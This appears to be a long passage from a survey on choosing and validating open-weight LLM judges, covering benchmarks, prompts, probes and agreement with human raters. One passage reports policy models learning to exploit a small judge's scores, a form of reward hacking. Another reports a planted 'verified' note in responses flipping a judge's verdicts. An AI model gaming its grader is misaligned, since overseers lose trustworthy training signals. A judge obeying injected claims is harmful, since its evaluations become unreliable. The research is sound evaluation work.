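Measurement error also makes it harder to rank models by their benchmark scores. On a test with 100 questions, a score of 90% has a standard error of 3 points. If three candidates score 88%, 90% and 91%, their order could easily change with another set of questions. Wrong answer keys can also matter for high-scoring models, because a large share of their few remaining errors may be errors in the test.

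Judging scores can also be very close together. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges with human annotators and found correlations of at least 0.80 for 36 of them. The open-weight Llama 3 70B came first with 0.880, followed by two other open models at 0.879 and GPT-4.5 at 0.874. No knowledge test could predict this order, because it is mostly noise. Almost any of the top judges would do for a task like this, so a team could choose the cheapest.

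Across a wide range of models, general ability does help with judging. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), where judges had to recognise which of two dialogues was between humans, newer and larger models generally did better, with clear exceptions. Lin and colleagues found that, across 11 models, those that answered more of a dataset's questions correctly were usually also better at grading answers to them. It is therefore reasonable to use MMLU to rule out a very weak model, but not to conclude from it that Qwen is a better judge than Llama or that either can replace GPT-5.

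The lower correlations for safety judging are more likely due to the mismatch between a knowledge test and a safety policy than to a narrow range of models, since the judges ranged from Tiny Aya to GPT-5.2.

### Obeying the output format

"Instruction following" in a judge can mean at least three abilities: giving its verdict in the required format, applying the criterion in the prompt, and noticing whether another model followed the instructions it was given. IFEval comes closest to measuring the first.

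Lacking that ability was a serious obstacle for early open judges. In 2023, "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested Vicuna-13B, a chat model built on LLaMA, as a cheap alternative to GPT-4. The paper presented pairs of similar answers to the model in both orders, using three versions of the prompt.

| Judge and prompt | Same verdict in both orders | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|
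| Vicuna-13B, default | 15.0% | 22.5% |
| Vicuna-13B, assistants renamed | 16.2% | 31.2% |
| Vicuna-13B, two scores instead of a winner | 11.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-3.5, default | 46.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4, default | 65.0% | 0.0% |

Many of the unreadable replies did contain a verdict, but Vicuna had often written it as a plain sentence instead of the letter the program required. Better formatting would have recovered these verdicts but would not have made Vicuna a good judge. With the default prompt, 77.5% of its results were readable, but only 15.0% were consistent, and most of the other readable results favoured whichever answer came first.

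The researchers then trained Vicuna on 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and had it choose between three fixed labels instead of writing text. Unreadable verdicts disappeared and consistency rose to 65.0%, the same as GPT-4's with the default prompt. But that training made it a specialised judge, so its results are weak evidence about instruction-tuned models in general.

Current open models seldom have trouble with the format, but a model can follow it perfectly and still judge badly. Subramanian ran Qwen3.5-4B, which is less than a third of Vicuna's size, with reasoning turned off and got a valid verdict on all 5,638 calls. Yet 43% of its JudgeBench verdicts changed when the answers swapped places, and its accuracy was only 66%.

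When a judge doesn't reply in the requested format, a program can often still recover its rating. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) had 17 open-weight judges rate summaries from 1 to 5. A program took the first valid number in each reply and, if it found none, prompted the judge once more with a higher limit on the reply's length. A team can check how well a model follows the format in minutes by running 100 items and counting the failures. This is more informative than an IFEval score because it uses the actual prompt.

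### Applying the criterion in the prompt

Alloula and colleagues' main finding was that a judge may give a perfectly formatted verdict that has little to do with the criterion in its prompt. They gave the judges a definition of safety that covered five categories, including misinformation, self-harm, and violence and hate, and that allowed neutral information about them. When they removed the definition, accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly. The judges had apparently already learned a similar definition of safety in training, so their good results with the definition in the prompt did not show that they were using it.

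The researchers next changed the definition of unsafe content. In one version, any mention of self-harm counted as safe and any mention of sexual content counted as unsafe. In a stricter version, even neutral information about any of the categories counted as unsafe, so the judges should have flagged a question about where to find help with self-harm. On the multilingual prompts, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts but changed only about 5% on average. Their accuracy dropped by up to 15 points under the new definitions.

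When the prompt defined mentions of ball sports as unsafe and everything else as safe, most judges applied this absurd rule almost perfectly to texts about sports and other harmless subjects, so they did not simply fail to understand the instructions. They had more trouble with texts that are unsafe in the ordinary sense. These texts didn't mention ball sports, so all of them should have counted as safe, but Tiny Aya and the Claude models got between 15% and 45% of them wrong.

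The judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the new definitions when the prompt avoided the word "safe" and asked them to sort texts into category 1 or category 2, with equivalent rules. On the multilingual prompts, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 68.1% under the self-harm and sexual content definition, but only from 54.1% to 55.9% under the stricter definition. When the judges assessed responses along with the prompts, the neutral category names lowered accuracy under the stricter definition from 68.4% to 49.4%. A team using neutral names would therefore need to check the verdicts against its own labels.

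Proprietary judges were no more likely than open-weight ones to apply a new definition. GPT-5.2 was among the most adaptable judges and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among the least. Adaptability was not significantly related to accuracy under the ordinary definition, so the usual agreement figures would not show how adaptable a judge is.

The judges adapted better to new facts than to new rules. When the prompt explained the unfamiliar slang or event, the average F1 score on the recent-events dataset rose by 0.06. With these explanations, Llama 3.1 70B performed about as well as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Irrelevant explanations did little harm. Adding a short explanation may therefore be an easy way to compensate for an open judge's outdated knowledge, though Qwen3-235B did slightly worse with the explanations.

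Safety may be an extreme case because developers train models on it so heavily. On Reddit summaries, asking for concision changed which of two systems GPT-4 preferred. Still, a judge may favor certain kinds of summary whatever the prompt says, and a team can check for this by reversing a criterion. If the judge is told to prefer the less detailed summary and still picks the more detailed one, the original criterion probably had little effect on its choice.

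Judges can also fail to follow an instruction to ignore something. Subramanian's prompt told every judge to ignore claims about grading inside the responses. A false note saying the answer had been verified still reversed 77% of Qwen3.5-4B's correct verdicts, even though that model had followed the output format on every call. The same note reversed 2% of correct verdicts for GPT-5.6 without reasoning.

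Sometimes the prompt is at fault. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that many rubrics list criteria without saying what to do when they conflict. If one response is safer and the other more concise, a rubric that lists both qualities does not determine a winner. The judge has to weigh the criteria itself, so high agreement with people shows that it weighs them as people do, not that it followed the rubric. An open judge and a proprietary one could both follow such a rubric and choose different winners. Resolving this takes a sentence in the rubric that ranks the criteria, rather than a judge that reasons better.

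According to *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a judge using a long rubric can give the same response different verdicts on one criterion, depending on which other criteria it assesses at the same time. A comparison between two judges is therefore fair only if both receive the same set of criteria in each request.

### Noticing when another model breaks an instruction

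Judges often have to decide whether a response did what the user asked. IFEval does not test this ability, and it covers only constraints that a program can check. A judge is useful for constraints that a program cannot check, such as "write this for a nervous beginner".

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability on 842 instructions and about 6,000 responses. Each instruction had a checklist of constraints, and people, or a program for some instructions, determined which constraints each response met. The judges answered yes or no to whether the response met each constraint. The table shows F1 scores for recognising met constraints and for recognising broken ones. The last column shows how well the judge ranked several responses to the same instruction, measured by Kendall's correlation, which compares the number of pairs in the right order with the number in the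 wrong order (1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

| Judge | Constraints met | Constraints broken | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 |
| GLM-4.6 (open) | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open) | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (open) | 0.840 | 0.251 | 0.181 |

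The scores for constraints met look good for every judge, but they mean little. The responses met 74.6% of the constraints, so a judge that always answered yes would have an F1 score of

2 × 0.746 / (1 + 0.746) = 0.85

Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B did no better than that. They missed most violations, which are what separate a bad response from a good one. The gap between open and proprietary judges was much wider here than on news summaries or MT-Bench. Even GPT-5-mini, a small proprietary model, was well ahead of the best open judge in the test.

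Newer open models seem to be better at this. Cao and colleagues tested recent open judges on what appears to be a pairwise version of the same benchmark. Kimi K3 was right 73.8% of the time and Gemma-4-31B 69.3%, but Llama-4-Maverick and Llama-4-Scout were slightly below 50%, about the same as guessing. These figures are not comparable with the rankings in the table, and the study included no proprietary judges, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains.

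*Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of instructions that go against what models usually learn in training, chose its judges by their grading accuracy rather than their general benchmark scores. It tested several strong models as judges on each type of instruction, used the most accurate one for each type, and then adjusted the prompts. Grading accuracy rose from 88% to 98%.

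## Choosing and adjusting an open judge by testing it on judging

A team can test how well a model judges by giving it judging tasks with known answers. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe choosing a judge this way in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*. They built Apertus 1.5, a pair of Swiss language models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and used open-weight judges to decide which responses the models should learn from.

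### Why Apertus needed a smaller judge

To build a fixed set of preference pairs, the team first had 24 models answer about 260,000 prompts. The open-weight Qwen3-235B then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. For each prompt, the team paired the answer with the highest average rating, as the preferred one, with the answer with the lowest, as the rejected one. Rating 6.2 million answers with a separate request for each criterion took about 25 million requests. At 1,000 input tokens a request, GPT-4o would have cost about $62,000 at the price quoted earlier.

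Qwen3-235B was also one of the 24 models that wrote answers, and it supplied 21.6% of the preferred ones. Qwen3.5-397B supplied only 16.2%, although the judge rated that model's answers slightly higher on average. The team acknowledges that it can't rule out self-preference.

In a later stage, the Apertus models trained on their own new answers. The smaller model wrote 12 answers to each prompt, the judge rated them, and training used the best and the worst. Since one model wrote all the answers, the judge could no longer favour some of them for coming from a related model. But the judge now had to keep up with the training run, and Qwen3-235B needed four nodes of the team's supercomputer, so the team looked for a judge that would fit on one. It also reduced the four ratings to helpfulness alone, because they mostly rose and fell together.

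### RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench

The team tested three candidate judges on JudgeBench, which pairs right answers with wrong ones, and on two benchmarks for reward models, which score outputs during training.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users. In five of the six categories, each prompt has one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The "focus" category tests whether a judge can detect off-topic responses. "Precise instructions" adds a constraint that a program can check, such as avoiding the letter "u", and only one of the four responses meets it. The "ties" category has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A judge does well on these if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and gives the right answers similar scores.

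GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the factuality labels, and Malik and colleagues kept only the items on which the two agreed. The factuality score therefore partly measures agreement with these two proprietary judges.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a judge can spot a small error despite differences in style. In one example, the wrong response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum entanglement instead of superposition. The right and wrong responses each come in three versions (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting), and pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The wrong response is longer or more heavily formatted in the "hard" comparisons, and the right response is in the "easy" ones. A judge that guessed would be correct 50% of the time.

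The table shows the accuracy of the three candidates when rating helpfulness, in percent.

| Test | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, average | 77.5 | 79.1 | 84.0 |
| RewardBench 2, average | 76.1 | 65.5 | 76.5 |
| – ties | 76.0 | 44.0 | 87.1 |
| – factuality | 80.4 | 68.0 | 77.9 |
| – precise instructions | 43.1 | 41.2 | 45.6 |
| – focus | 87.5 | 77.0 | 81.4 |
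| – safety | 94.7 | 91.6 | 91.8 |
| – maths | 74.9 | 71.0 | 75.4 |
| RM-Bench, average | 79.3 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| – easy | 88.5 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| – hard | 67.9 | 69.2 | 80.9 |

The team chose Qwen3.6-27B, which had the highest average on all three benchmarks and was much cheaper to run than Qwen3-235B.

### What the averages conceal

On RewardBench 2, the 27B model's lead over the 235B model depends on how the categories are weighted. The official score weights them equally, so the 102 prompts about ties count as much as the 495 about focus. If each prompt counts equally, the 235B model leads 81.8 to 79.7. It was better at factuality, focus and safety, and the 27B model made up the difference almost entirely on ties.

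The 35B model's collapse on ties, which Xu and colleagues blame for its low average, explains only half of its gap to the 235B model. Without the ties category, it would still be more than 6 points behind, mainly because of lower scores on factuality and focus. It scored slightly higher than the 235B model on JudgeBench, so a team that tested only on JudgeBench would have missed these weaknesses.

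All three candidates were poor at judging precise instructions. With 160 prompts, the standard error is about 4 points, so the differences between them mean little. Asking explicitly about instruction following did not help. Qwen3-235B scored 40.6% with that rubric and 43.1% when it rated helpfulness. Some proprietary judges had the same weakness. Malik and colleagues measured 41.9% for Claude Opus 4 but 61.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the better of two prompts for each model.

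The rubric had a large effect on how well the judge handled style. Qwen3-235B's accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons rose from 67.9% to 80.4% when it rated truthfulness instead of helpfulness, close to the 27B model's 80.9%. The 27B model was probably still the right choice because it had a clear lead on JudgeBench. But much of the apparent difference between two models can come from how well one prompt suits each of them.

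### Why errors cost more in training

When a judge only compares finished systems, random errors pull the win rate towards 50% but don't change the systems. In training, the model learns from the errors. Picking the best of many answers also picks out answers that the judge overrates. Suppose each rating is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 12 ratings will then be about

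1.63 × √2 = 2.3

above average. Half of that, 1.15, is real quality and the other half is error. If the errors are random, they differ from prompt to prompt and teach the model little. If the judge consistently overrates long answers, every batch pushes the model towards writing longer ones.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a severe case of models learning to exploit a judge. The models were trained with a small judge, a fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B that did not reason before scoring. Their scores from that judge kept rising, while their scores from the much larger gpt-oss-120b fell to a very low level. Letting the small judge reason first reduced the problem but did not remove it. A 27B judge should be harder to exploit, but its scores alone would not show whether a model was exploiting it.

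The weakness on precise instructions was a concern for Apertus because about 15% of the preference prompts were of this kind. When the team trained the 70B model on the fixed pairs alone, its average score over all benchmarks rose from 54.0 to 56.1, but its instruction-following score fell from 88.5 to 84.1. Bad labels may have contributed, as may the doubling in answer length, since a longer answer has more chances to break a constraint. Training on the model's own answers left the score at 88.5. An earlier training stage had already used programs that check constraints to teach the model to follow instructions. Where such programs exist, they are a better source of labels than a judge.

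Benchmark scores only roughly predict how useful a judge will be in training. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, and the quality of the picks correlated at 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. When they trained models with 17 of the reward models, those scoring from about 50 to 68 gave similar results, as long as the reward model and the trained model had the same origin. The Apertus team compared its candidate judges only on benchmarks. Training the same small model once with each judge would have been a more direct test.

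### A search over 4,480 judge settings

The prompt can matter as much as the model, so it makes sense to choose them together. Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) did this in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* with seven open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. They combined each model with 80 prompts, four temperatures, and either one or both orders of the answers, for 4,480 settings.

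Ranking a set of systems with every judge, as earlier work did, would have cost about $2 million. The researchers instead measured how often each judge agreed with existing votes from Chatbot Arena, a method that needs far fewer verdicts to tell judges apart. With 6,500 verdicts, agreement with people distinguished a 72B judge from a 32B one (0.50 against 0.48, with standard deviations of 0.006). The rank correlations, 0.88 and 0.90, were too noisy to distinguish them.

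They also dropped weak settings early. They tested all 4,480 settings on 400 battles, the best 1,200 on 1,200 battles, and the best 400 on 3,548. This took 4.7 million verdicts instead of 15.9 million, and the search cost about $2,000. At each step they considered price as well as accuracy, so a cheap judge could stay in the search if no other judge was both cheaper and more accurate.

The best settings usually had the judge score each answer from 0 to 10 instead of naming a winner. Low temperatures and averaging over both orders of the answers helped. Asking for an explanation, or for the judge's own answer to the question, tended to hurt. These results may not carry over to maths, because most Arena questions have no single right answer, or to newer reasoning models, because none of the seven models was trained to reason at length.

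Salinas and colleagues then tested the best judge in each of three size classes on new data. Agreement counts ties, so guessing gives 0.33.

| Judge | Agreement, Arena votes | Agreement, PandaLM test set | Rank correlation with Arena, 20 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the longer answer | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Small (under 10B) | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Medium (up to 32B) | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
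| Large (up to 72B) | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | – | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | – | – |

The medium judge did slightly better than the large one on two of the three tests, and the large judge did better on the third, the Arena votes. The rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.86 have standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.09, so the two judges could be equally good. A team with one graphics card would lose little by using the medium judge.

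The open judges did about as well as the proprietary ones and cost much less. The large open judge cost $0.48 per thousand comparisons, compared with $1.20 for GPT-4o-mini and about $50 for GPT-4. The comparison favours the open judges somewhat, because the proprietary ones used existing prompts and did not go through the search.

A smaller search can mislead a team that has few labels. With 400 battles, an agreement rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points, so when many settings are compared, part of the apparent winner's lead is probably luck. The final score has to come from battles not used in the search. Tuning for agreement can also strengthen biases that voters share, such as a preference for long answers. It did not seem to worsen position bias, since the judges that agreed more with people also changed their verdicts less often when the order of the answers was swapped.

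### What access to the weights adds

Downloaded weights keep the judge fixed, but its results can still differ slightly between runs. Xu and colleagues found that two programs for running the same model gave numerically different results, and they avoided mixing the two within any series of scores.

The weights also give access to the probability of every possible verdict. Suppose a judge rates two summaries from 1 to 5. It assigns the first a 60% probability of a 4 and 40% of a 5, and the second 60% of a 4 and 40% of a 3. The most likely rating is 4 for both, but the means are 4.4 and 3.6. The Apertus team used such means as its ratings. With whole-number ratings, many of the 12 answers to a prompt would have tied for best or worst.

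*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean of a judge's verdict distribution with its most likely verdict, using GPT-4o and three small open models. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When the judges rated one response at a time without giving an explanation, using the mean raised accuracy on the original RewardBench from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o.

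Nearly all of that gain comes from breaking ties. Llama's most likely ratings were tied on 35% of the pairs, and a tie earned half a point. The mean picked the better response on 69% of those pairs, which adds

0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50) = 0.067

or 6.7 of the 7.1 points. The method should therefore help less when a judge already separates most outputs. It also works badly with written explanations. Once a judge has argued for a rating, it assigns nearly all the probability to that rating, and Llama's accuracy with the mean was only 72.7% when it explained itself first.

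Verdict probabilities are not exclusive to open models, since OpenAI's service supplied them for GPT-4o. But a company can stop offering them.

### Signals inside the model

Only open weights let outsiders read a judge's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict human preferences from the activations of 50 open-weight judges, without changing the judges. The table shows accuracy in percent on six of the eight benchmarks. The second column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the lengths of the answers.

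| Benchmark | Length alone | Judge's verdict, both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 68.4 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar, adversarial part | 80 | 45.6 | 84.6 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 69.7 | 75.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 61.6 | 63.1 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| HH | 49 | 58.2 | 55.5 |

On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better, the verdicts were worse than guessing and the probe was right 84.6% of the time. Length could explain much of the probe's accuracy, because always picking the shorter answer would be right 80% of the time. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of length, position and other surface features before training the probe. Its accuracy fell to 68.6%, still well above that of the verdicts and the 50.7% that a probe reached with shuffled labels. The judges' activations thus contained some information about quality that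 their verdicts did not reflect.

The probe helped little or not at all on Chatbot Arena, JudgeBench and HH. It also gave no advantage when judges rated one answer at a time against a rubric. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest training a classifier on length alone before building a probe, and using the probe only if that classifier is right about 75% of the time or more. Across the eight benchmarks, the length classifier's accuracy correlated at 0.90 with the probe's gain over the verdict.

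That check also reveals a problem with the benchmarks. If length alone identifies the better answer in 96% of the RewardBench 2 pairs used here, a judge's score on those pairs depends heavily on how length affects its verdicts.

Strong judges gain less from the probe. The weakest quarter of the judges improved from 50% to 65% on average, and the strongest quarter from 67% to 73%. The probe also needs human labels from the kind of data it will judge. When Mukherjee and Sitaram gave each method 256 labels, the probe averaged 68.2% over four benchmarks, compared with 61.7% for prompting the judge to ignore length and position.

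Better labels can also improve training. A 1.5B model trained on a 7B judge's verdicts on adversarial LLMBar chose the better answer in 46% of test pairs. It reached 79% when trained on the probe's labels and 83% when trained on human labels. However, the test had only 80 pairs, and the model may have learned mostly to prefer short answers. On RewardBench 2, the probe's labels improved results by only 1 to 3 points.

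### Judges trained on GPT-4's verdicts

Open models can also be fine-tuned for judging. JudgeLM and Prometheus 2 were trained this way on judgments written by GPT-4. The main objection to such models is that they generalise poorly to texts unlike their training data. Salinas and colleagues found that JudgeLM-7B agreed with 42% of the Arena votes, no more than a rule that always picks the longer answer. An ordinary model of similar size with a tuned prompt reached 45% at a fortieth of the cost.

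Prometheus-2-7B did somewhat better in the study by Wang and colleagues, scoring at best 75.2% on RewardBench, compared with 72.1% for the ordinary Mistral-7B and 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Choosing a newer general model therefore helped more than training an older one to judge. Fine-tuning can also damage abilities a judge already had. When Mukherjee and Sitaram fine-tuned a 24B Mistral model on 3,349 human labels, its accuracy on safety comparisons fell from 72% to 57%, though they did not tune the training settings.

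A specially trained model can still generalise well. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with only 8 billion parameters, scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5%. But it returns only a score for each response, so a team cannot give it a new rubric the way they could with a prompted judge.

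## Checks against people that overturn the usual assumptions

Even a good judging benchmark only approximates a team's actual task. Teams also rely on weaker signs that a judge is sound, such as the model's newness, the stability of its scores, or its agreement with other judges. Several studies from 2026 compared judges with people grading the same outputs and found that these signs can be misleading.

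### Older and open judges that matched experts better

In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) had language models turn English requirements into logical formulas that a program can verify. The formula for "the drone can guarantee that it will return to base sooner or later" names the drone, adds a symbol for "eventually", and ends with a label for the goal, such as "at_base". Experts wrote reference formulas for the 218 requirements in the test set. A program accepted any formula that matched the reference apart from spacing and notation, and six judges ruled on the rest. All six had the same prompt, with an instruction to accept a renamed label if it was clearly based on the English sentence.

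To check the judges, two experts independently labelled 599 of the formulas. They disagreed on three and settled two of those by discussion, which left 598 labels.

| Judge | Type | Agreement with experts | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | open | 81.8% | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open | 73.7% | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | proprietary | 72.7% | 0.44 |
| Gemma-2-27B | open | 59.4% | 0.25 |
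| GPT-5.4 | proprietary | 56.9% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | proprietary | 50.7% | 0.16 |

The two newest proprietary judges agreed least with the experts. A Llama model from 2024 agreed with them most, and the team ran it on its own hardware in a version compressed to 4 bits per parameter. The judges agreed only moderately with each other, with kappas from 0.19 to 0.62 and a mean of 0.49, so the team could not have told from that agreement alone which one to trust.

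GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were too strict about names. For example, they rejected formulas that used "patient_discharged" where the reference had "discharged". Both rejected 1,167 formulas that Llama accepted. The experts had labelled 186 of these and agreed with Llama on 160.

Aruta and colleagues conclude that models that are better at writing formulas are worse at judging them. Six judges are too few to show that, and only two of them, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, also wrote formulas. Gemma-2-27B, an old open model, judged about as badly as GPT-5.4.

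Llama was also the most lenient judge, and the experts' sample deliberately included extra formulas that the judges disagreed about. Most of the formulas that Llama alone accepted and the two strict judges rejected were fine, which favours a lenient judge. A strict judge could do better on outputs with many subtle errors. The same Llama model missed most violations in the instruction-following test described earlier.

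The experts' labels are also open to doubt. In one of the cases they settled by discussion, they accepted a formula that swapped the two sides of every "until", which seems to change the meaning. All six judges had rejected that formula.

The choice of judge also changed how open and proprietary systems compared. The next table shows the percentage of correct translations. The proprietary models had a few examples in the prompt, and the small open models had the same examples plus fine-tuning on this task.

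| System | Llama as judge | Average of six judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.6 | 68.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, fine-tuned | 84.4 | 73.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, fine-tuned | 81.8 | 72.8 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 76.6 | 66.5 |

With Llama as the judge, GPT-5.4 and the best open system are tied. Averaged over all six judges, the open system leads by a statistically significant 5 points. The same change moves GPT-4.1 from 8 points ahead of Mistral-7B to 4 points behind it.

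The fine-tuned models had learned the dataset's naming conventions, so more of their formulas matched the reference exactly and never reached a judge. About 46% of GPT-4.1's correct answers depended on a judge accepting them, compared with 23% to 29% for the strongest fine-tuned systems. A judge that is strict about names therefore lowers GPT-4.1's score more than theirs. Family preference can't explain the result, since GPT-5.4 accepted only 63.4% of its own translations. Averaging the judges' verdicts did not solve the problem because several judges made the same mistake.

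### Repeatable scores that people do not share

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) tested whether a judge that gives an output the same score every time is reliable, using two small open judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-2, a tiny model with 124 million parameters, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100, and each judge scored it three times with the same rubric.

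Llama scored answers more consistently than Qwen but less accurately. It gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers, compared with 92.3% for Qwen. Both models' scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, with Pearson correlations of 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen. Llama's scores were 23 points too high on average, and Qwen's were almost 10 points too high.

This can happen because repeatability sets an upper limit on accuracy but no lower limit. If two runs of a judge correlate at R, the scores from one run can correlate with people's scores at no more than √R. With R = 0.81, the limit is 0.9. A judge that counted commas would have an R of 1, but its scores might not correlate with people's at all. Likewise, a judge that gives the same verdict in both orders of a pair isn't necessarily accurate.

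Tiwari does not report the judges' temperature. At a temperature of 0, a model gives nearly the same reply each time, so the high repeatability may be due more to the setting than to the judges. Averaging repeated runs would have removed very little error, because the three scores were almost always identical.

The two judges' scores correlated at 0.531 with each other, but at only 0.275 and 0.340 with people's. If the judges' scores had shared only the quality that people saw, their correlation would have been about 0.275 × 0.340 = 0.09. Most of their agreement must have come from something that the human scores did not reflect.

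This is weak evidence about large open judges, since both models were small and old and the answers came from a very weak model. The nine people's scores also had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, which is remarkably high for a scale of 0 to 100, and the paper doesn't say who the people were.

Agreement between larger, newer judges is still no substitute for a human check. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared five LLM judges on responses from an AI coach for dental hygiene students. On six of seven qualities, the open models Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B had rank correlations with the proprietary Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol that were not clearly lower than the proprietary judges' correlation with each other. But that correlation was only 0.34 to 0.58, and no dental expert had graded the responses. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39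 responses for invented claims when none of the other four judges did. It may have been wrong, or the others may have missed the problem, and DeShong and colleagues say that only expert grading can settle this.

### Scoring a person in the same way as the judge

When people disagree about an output, it is harder to define a good result for a judge. Researchers usually combine the human ratings into one label, such as the median, and compare how well the judge agrees with that label to how well people agree with each other. This comparison favours the judge, because a combined label is less noisy than one person's rating.

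Suppose that any two people's ratings correlate at c. One person's correlation with the average of k other people is then

c√(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

If two people's ratings correlate at 0.50, one person's ratings correlate at 0.65 with the average of five other people's. A judge that correlates at 0.60 with that average therefore does worse than a person on the same test, though it looks better when its 0.60 is compared with the 0.50 between two people.

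He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, compared each human rater's ratings with the median of the other raters' ratings. Unlike the human upper bound in JUDGE-BENCH, this median excludes the person's own rating. They used three sets of software-engineering ratings, which covered code summaries, messages describing code changes, and code readability.

The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for 400 change messages, which six people had rated from 0 to 4 on how well they explained the reason for the change. The judge was GPT-4.

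| Messages | Share | GPT-4 and the median | People with each other | Held-out person and the median of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| All six ratings equal | 21% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ratings one point apart | 29% | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Ratings two or more points apart | 50% | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

GPT-4 beats people overall in the usual comparison, and by a wide margin on the disputed messages. When it is compared with a held-out person, it is slightly behind overall, and its lead on the disputed messages shrinks to 0.06, which could be chance. The overall figure also does not show how far GPT-4 fell short on messages that people easily agreed on.

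Sorting items by how much people disagree creates a further distortion, because items count as disputed when the human ratings are far apart, whatever the judge's rating. Suppose three people rate a summary 2, 3 and 5. Their ratings are 2, 0.5 and 2.5 points from the median of the other two, or 1.7 on average. A judge that gives the summary a 4 is only one point from the median of all three, so it appears to do better than the people.

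He and colleagues tested for this effect with summaries of Java and Python code. On disputed summaries, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median was 0.43 higher than a held-out person's in both languages. They then put a person in the judge's place and used the disagreement between the other two raters to decide which summaries were disputed. That person's lead was 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo on the same summaries. GPT-4-turbo's apparent advantage is therefore no evidence that it judges disputed summaries better than people do.

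Across all items, the best judges from the original studies scored below the held-out people in all nine comparisons. Newer proprietary models did not consistently do better. For the change messages, He and colleagues also calculated a single score for proprietary and open judges. The score is 0 for random ratings and 1 for a judge whose ratings are as close to individual people's ratings as those are to each other. It gives more weight to messages on which people agree.

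| Judge | Describes the change | Explains the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.791 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 | 0.746 | 0.869 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.720 | 0.795 |
| QwQ-32B (open) | 0.701 | 0.914 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.695 | 0.746 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open) | 0.685 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (open) | 0.584 | 0.524 |

QwQ-32B was clearly ahead of the three newer proprietary models on explaining the reason, while Qwen2.5-72B was well behind. Llama was about level with GPT-5.5 on both criteria. The newer models used a prompt that earlier researchers had found to work best with older judges, so they might have done better with a different one.

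### What a check against people needs

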